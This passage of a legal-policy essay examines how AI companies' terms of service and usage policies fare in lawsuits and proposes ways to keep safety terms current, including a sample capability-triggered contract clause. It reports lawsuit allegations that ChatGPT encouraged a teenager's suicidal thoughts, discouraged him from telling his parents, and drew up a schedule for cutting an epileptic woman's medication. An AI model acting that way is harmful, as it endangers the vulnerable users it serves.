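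But the old wording doesn't explain why the images kept appearing. Many of the requests and images were public posts on a site that xAI owned, so the company could have found them without better monitoring. It said it would suspend users who made such images, yet Davidson and colleagues write that little had been done to stop the practice. In mid-January, after regulators in Britain and California opened investigations, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. That change could protect people even from users who never read the policy, because Grok was making the images.

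xAI did go to court over its terms that month, but against someone who said Grok had harmed her. Ashley St. Clair had sued the company in New York over sexualised images of her. xAI countersued in Texas, arguing that its user agreement required her to bring the case there. The clause it tried to enforce protects the company from inconvenient lawsuits and does nothing to prevent such images.

### Terms as a defence when users die

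Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They claim that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. They also allege that OpenAI could block conversations about self-harm, as it did requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to (*OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, Bloomberg Government, 2025).

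In its answer that November, OpenAI argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. Under the terms it cited, users under 18 need a parent's consent, and users must not use ChatGPT for self-harm, get around its safeguards or rely on its output alone. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to behave.

OpenAI used the terms here as evidence of who was at fault. It didn't have to own a copyright or prove damages, so most of Henderson and Lemley's doubts don't apply. But the same terms could hurt OpenAI, because product liability law generally expects a manufacturer to prepare for misuse it can foresee, and a written ban on self-harm suggests that OpenAI foresaw it.

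The case has moved slowly. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated it with 12 similar cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years. In August the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law, which also represents the Raines, filed three more suits against OpenAI in October.

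State and federal courts could also reach different conclusions. In April a federal judge refused to put a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide on hold during a state case about the death of his mother, whom he had killed (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

OpenAI changed its product before any verdict. On the day the Raines sued, it published plans to improve how ChatGPT blocks harmful content and to make emergency services easier to reach. It added parental controls the next month. It has also issued two new versions of its usage policy since then, so a ruling on the terms Adam accepted may come several versions too late to guide OpenAI's drafters.

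### Safer products or better excuses?

A successful defence based on the terms could weaken a company's reason to make its product safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects to pay $10 million in damages for one kind of harm. A $4 million safeguard would reduce the damages to $3 million, saving $7 million, so it is worth buying. Now suppose a clause that costs almost nothing defeats 80% of the claims. The expected damages fall to $2 million without the safeguard and $0.6 million with it. The safeguard now saves only $1.4 million, which is less than it costs, even though just as many people get hurt without it as before.

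Health advice may become a test of this. OpenAI's terms said its services were "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". Davidson and colleagues point out that OpenAI nevertheless launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and said that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If the disclaimer works as a defence, OpenAI can encourage health questions while leaving users with much of the risk.

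Many AI companies use their terms to limit users' legal claims against them. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined the terms of 86 AI tools. A substantial majority required users to bring disputes where the company is based, ruled out negligence claims and strictly capped damages. About half (51%) required arbitration, and 47% barred class actions. An earlier study of online services found higher shares, 66% and 65%, so AI companies aren't unusually aggressive in this respect.

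These clauses also reduce what drafters can learn from lawsuits. Arbitration is usually private, so other companies may never hear why a term failed. Without class actions, people with small losses have little reason to sue. Even when a court clearly rejects a clause, companies may keep it because it can discourage users from making a claim.

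## What drafting arrangements could keep the terms current?

Lawsuits have given drafters little reason to revisit an outdated safety term, but a contract or a law can give them one. Five arrangements could help keep safety terms current, each by removing a different obstacle.

| Arrangement | Obstacle it removes | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Review or expiry dates | Nobody rereads a term that causes no complaints | Cotton trading, California's AI law |
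| Separable clauses | A change to one clause can upset others | Financial derivatives |
| A shared text with a maintainer | Nobody wants to go first or pay for the drafting | Construction, derivatives, mergers, AI licences |
| Legal duties to publish or update | The company doesn't pay for harm to outsiders | The EU and California |
| Revision after a named event | One side can refuse to reopen a signed contract | Derivatives, OpenAI's deal with Microsoft |

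### Review dates and expiry dates

The American cotton industry trades under its own private rules, which it revises periodically. Bernstein (2001) found that the institutions behind these rules work "extraordinarily well". Regular revision is probably only part of the reason. Bad rules also hurt the traders themselves, so they will ask for better ones.

A review date would add little to Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies, because the companies already revise them about once a year. It would be more useful in a contract that locks in one version of the policy for three years.

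An expiry date puts more pressure on drafters because the term disappears if they do nothing. That is dangerous for a prohibition, since a weapons ban could lapse because nobody renewed it in time. Expiry dates suit exceptions better. If a partner's exemption from OpenAI's policy ended after a year, the public rule would apply again unless OpenAI renewed the exemption.

Setting a date in the original licence for the terms to change is one of the few ways to change them for copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Software developers already have templates for this, including PolyForm Countdown, which the lawyer Mitchell calls a form "for changing your license later". Mitchell describes another template as a way to separate a licence's rules from "how we relax them". A licence that became stricter over time would be harder to promote, because people could choose a model under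 Apache 2.0 instead.

### Clauses that can change separately

In *Modularity in Contracts*, Smith (2006) compares standard clauses to modules in a computer program. If printing code is scattered throughout a program, a programmer who improves it may break something else. If one module handles all the printing, the programmer can replace just that module. A contract clause is similarly easy to replace if it has few cross-references to the rest of the contract.

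Smith sampled contracts filed in 2003 and 2004. Of 220 clauses on governing law, 215 named a single jurisdiction. Severability clauses keep the rest of a contract in force if a court strikes out one part, and 147 of the 156 in the sample applied to the whole contract. Drafting guides recommend naming the terms without which the contract should end, but few drafters did. Smith thinks they avoided tailored clauses because those depend too much on the rest of the contract. But copying would produce the same uniformity, so the figures are weak evidence of deliberate design.

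The derivatives market is a clearer case of deliberate design. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The market's main trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), publishes a master agreement that may govern two firms' dealings for ten to fifteen years. The law professor Gelpern explains that separate documents cover collateral, product definitions and individual trades, so ISDA can write definitions for a new product without reopening the master agreement.

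AI usage policies are already separate documents, but other parts of the contract depend on them. For example, a new usage rule on forklifts can also change who pays when a forklift injures someone. A drafter could let the developer enforce a new rule immediately but have it affect liability only after, say, 90 days.

When a contract is split up, fewer people also understand all of it. Gelpern points out that derivatives traders may never see the master agreement, while the lawyers may know little about the economics of each trade. Similarly, an engineer who connects a model to a robot may never read the usage policy.

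### A shared text

If drafters are each waiting for someone else to change a clause, one organisation could maintain a text that they all follow. Davis (2006), in *The Role of Nonprofits in the Production of Boilerplate*, gives four reasons why a non-profit might write such a text differently from a company. It may consider costs and benefits that a company ignores, users may trust its assurances, experts may volunteer their time, and it pays less tax.

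The first reason matters most for AI, because a non-profit could consider harm to outsiders. But most of the non-profits that Davis found writing contracts were trade associations, which answer to their members. Associations with both buyers and sellers as members tend to write more even-handed forms. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack is usually neither a buyer nor a seller, so outsiders would also need to help draft a safety text.

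An industry can have more than one shared text. The American Institute of Architects has distributed building contracts since 1888, and the Associated General Contractors began writing its own, apparently because it saw shortcomings in the architects' versions. In England and Canada, the construction associations worked together on a single set. A rival text gives users an alternative if the first becomes outdated, but it also divides the network benefits.

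Publishing a good text doesn't guarantee that lawyers will use it. *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements* (Anderson and Manns, 2016) used software to match 12,000 merger agreements from a 20-year period with the earlier deals lawyers had copied them from. Lawyers routinely rewrote more than half of the text, although the substance was similar. When the same client did repeated deals, about 70% of the text stayed the same, which suggests that many of the edits in other deals were unnecessary.

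Anderson and Manns propose shared "base documents" that lawyers would adapt only where a deal needs it. The American Bar Association had already published a model merger agreement, but lawyers almost completely ignored it. Law firms' efforts to introduce standard forms also tend to fail, because lawyers in a hurry start from a deal they already know. Anderson and Manns think ISDA succeeded because its members included the companies that used the contracts and benefited from cheaper drafting. Large AI customers might therefore be better sponsors for a shared text than the developers' lawyers.

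ISDA also has a good solution to the problem of going first. When the law or the market changes, it publishes a set of amendments called a protocol. A firm accepts the amendments by sending ISDA one letter, and they then apply to its contracts with every other firm that has accepted them. But this only works if firms want the change. ISDA published a new master agreement in 2002, and years later many firms that weren't dealers still used the 1992 version because they thought the new one favoured dealers.

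A shared text can also spread one bad clause to every contract that uses it. In October 1998, Japan was about to nationalise Long-Term Credit Bank, which had derivatives contracts with a face value of at least $450 billion on ISDA's forms. The government's legal term for the takeover, "special public administration", could have counted as a default. If the bank's trading partners had all closed their contracts at once, they might have driven down the yen and pushed up interest rates. Officials and ISDA, the organisation that had spread the clause, contained the danger by finding a safer phrase, "temporary nationalization", which ISDA publicly endorsed.

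IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, took more than five years to produce its *Standard For Responsible AI Licensing* (2024), from September 2019 to November 2024. In that time, BigScience, Stability AI and Meta all released models with use restrictions. A process this slow can't keep a list of dangerous uses current, but the standard mainly sets out how to build a licence. According to IEEE (2025), it specifies the nature of the required clauses, lets developers add others and covers how they should define derivative works.

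In 2025, McDuff and colleagues expected the standard to make licences more coherent and easier to track. Their data end about six months after it was published, which is too soon to tell whether it did. One online shop sells the 19-page standard for €56, while the website that generates RAILs is free. If small research teams use the standard at all, they will probably do so through tools like that website.

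Rival developers that write a text together must also consider competition law. Patterson (2010), in *Standardization of Standard-Form Contracts*, argues that a standard contract shared by several firms can increase competition among them. For example, customers can compare prices more easily when the terms are the same. But developers could also use a shared text to agree on liability limits, or to shut out rivals by banning the use of outputs to train other models. A safety text would be easier to defend if it left out those subjects and each developer were free to depart from it.

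### Duties to publish and update

The EU's AI Act requires model providers to keep the usage policies in their documentation up to date (Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*), so they can't leave an old policy on file after replacing it. But a provider can meet this duty by accurately documenting a policy that no longer covers the main dangers.

California requires large developers of frontier models to update their framework for managing catastrophic risks every year, but this is a separate document from their usage terms. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that when these developers release or modify a model, they must also publish a report that includes both the restrictions on its use and the results of their risk assessments. If a developer reports that its model can attack power grids but has no rule against hacking, any reader can see the gap.

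American card issuers changed little beyond what the CARD Act required, so an annual duty to update the framework probably won't improve usage policies by itself. A legislature could also require developers to explain how their restrictions address each serious risk they report. Even then, a report published at release wouldn't cover a danger discovered six months later.

### Revision after a named event

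The parties to a contract can specify what will happen if a particular event occurs. ISDA used this method when regulators were phasing out LIBOR, a set of interest rates on which many contracts depended. It wrote replacement terms that would apply after an official announcement, and firms could add them to existing contracts through a protocol. On 5 March 2021, Britain's financial regulator announced the end of the rates, and ISDA (2021) confirmed the same day that this was a trigger for all 35 versions of LIBOR. Nobody had to negotiate, because the replacement terms were already written and it was clear whether the regulator had made the announcement.

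OpenAI and Microsoft had much more trouble with a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was a commercial term, not a safety term, but it shows how hard it is to write a trigger based on what AI can do. Willison (2026) reconstructs the clause's changes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

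| Date | How the companies dealt with AGI |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft licensed "pre-AGI technologies", and OpenAI's charter defined AGI as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" |
| 2023 | AGI reportedly meant systems able to earn early investors their maximum profit, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | An independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI |
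| April 2026 | Payments run until 2030 and Microsoft's licence until 2032, whatever the technology can do |

The 2023 definition used profit, which was easier to measure than the charter's criterion but is a poor measure of intelligence. The expert panel was there to decide whether AGI had been reached, and Microsoft (2025) added that its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 if the panel hadn't verified AGI by then. Six months later the companies dropped the trigger. OpenAI (2026) said the new agreement offered flexibility and certainty. With so much money at stake, both companies had good reason to replace an uncertain event with a date. A safety trigger is more likely to last if its consequences are modest.

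### A sample clause

Suppose a company that tests banks' computer security signs a three-year contract for a hosted model. The contract fixes the usage policy at signing but puts the rules on hacking in a separate Schedule B. The following clause would let those rules change. Its numbers are illustrative.

1. *Trigger.* The trigger occurs when a model supplied under this contract, working without human help, takes full control of at least 5 of the 20 test networks in Schedule A in each of two runs.
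2. *Decision.* The independent evaluator named in Schedule A decides whether the trigger has occurred. The evaluator tests each new model within 10 days of release, and any model within 10 days of a request from either party, using the best tools publicly available. The evaluator may replace a test network if its solution has leaked.
3. *Provisional notice.* If the developer's own test meets the threshold, the developer may notify the customer and must request an evaluation the same day. The notice lapses when the evaluator rejects it, or after 10 days without a decision.
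4. *Interim rule.* From 24 hours after a provisional notice or the evaluator's finding, the customer may let the model exploit a security flaw only if the system's owner has agreed in writing and a named employee has approved the attempt. All other uses continue.
5. *Deadline.* The parties must agree on a new Schedule B within 30 days of the evaluator's finding.
6. *Disagreement.* If they miss the deadline, each party gives the arbitrator named in Schedule A one proposal. Within 15 days, the arbitrator must choose the proposal that reduces the risk more at a reasonable cost. The interim rule applies until then. Neither proposal may allow a use that the old Schedule B prohibited.
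7. *False alarms.* If the evaluator rejects a provisional notice, the developer refunds the customer's fees for the days on which the interim rule applied.

### A real danger and a false alarm

Suppose the contract runs from January 2027 to December 2029, and the first model takes over only one test network. On 3 July 2028, the developer releases a new model. On 11 July, the evaluator reports that the new model took over nine networks in one run and eleven in the other. The interim rule applies from 12 July, and the parties have until 10 August to agree on new rules. If they can't, the arbitrator chooses by 25 August. Without the clause, the old rules would have applied for almost 18 months after the release.

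The clause still leaves the new model unrestricted for nine days. The developer could shorten this gap by testing the model before release and sending a provisional notice on the first day. It could also adjust its classifiers within hours, and the clause would then mainly cover authorised work that the classifiers let through.

Now suppose that on 5 March 2029 another model takes over six networks in each run of the developer's own test. The developer sends a notice, and the interim rule starts the next day. On 12 March the evaluator finds that the solutions to five of the networks had leaked into the training data. On replacement networks, the model succeeds once in the first run and twice in the second, so the notice lapses.

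The company has had to approve every attempt for six days. At 40 attempts a day and 15 minutes each, that is 60 hours of work. This is a nuisance, but the company could keep using the model for other things, and it gets six days' fees back. If the clause had suspended the service instead, the company might have had to stop work for its clients. And if many customers had signed the same clause, one faulty test could have cut them all off at once, much as one phrase nearly did with the Japanese bank's contracts.

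A precise trigger can also miss the danger it was meant to detect. A model might become very good at writing fraudulent emails without taking over any test network. By 2029, the networks in Schedule A may also be so easy to take over that every model meets the threshold. The parties would need to update the test as well, and a yearly review would be a good time to do it.

When it signs, the customer can't know what the new Schedule B will contain, which makes the contract harder to price. But the uncertainty is smaller than under a clause that adopts the usage policy "as updated", because only the rules on hacking can change and the developer can't choose the final wording alone. The second limit also reduces the legal risk, since some American courts have refused to enforce changes that a company made alone and without notice. The evaluator and the arbitrator cost money, however, so the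 clause makes sense for a large contract but not for a small business that signs up online.

### Using the same tools to weaken protections

All five arrangements can also help remove protections. The Pentagon combined standard wording with a 180-day deadline to remove restrictions from its AI contracts. Separable clauses would make removal easier, because a buyer could delete a weapons ban without changing the rest of the contract. A trade body under pressure from its members could drop the ban from hundreds of contracts at once.

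The sample clause prevents this by barring any use that the old rules prohibited. Such a rule would be too rigid for a whole usage policy. For example, it would have blocked Anthropic's later exception for medical and safety uses of emotion recognition. A better arrangement would let urgent restrictions take effect within days, but require a published reason and a waiting period before anyone loosens a rule.
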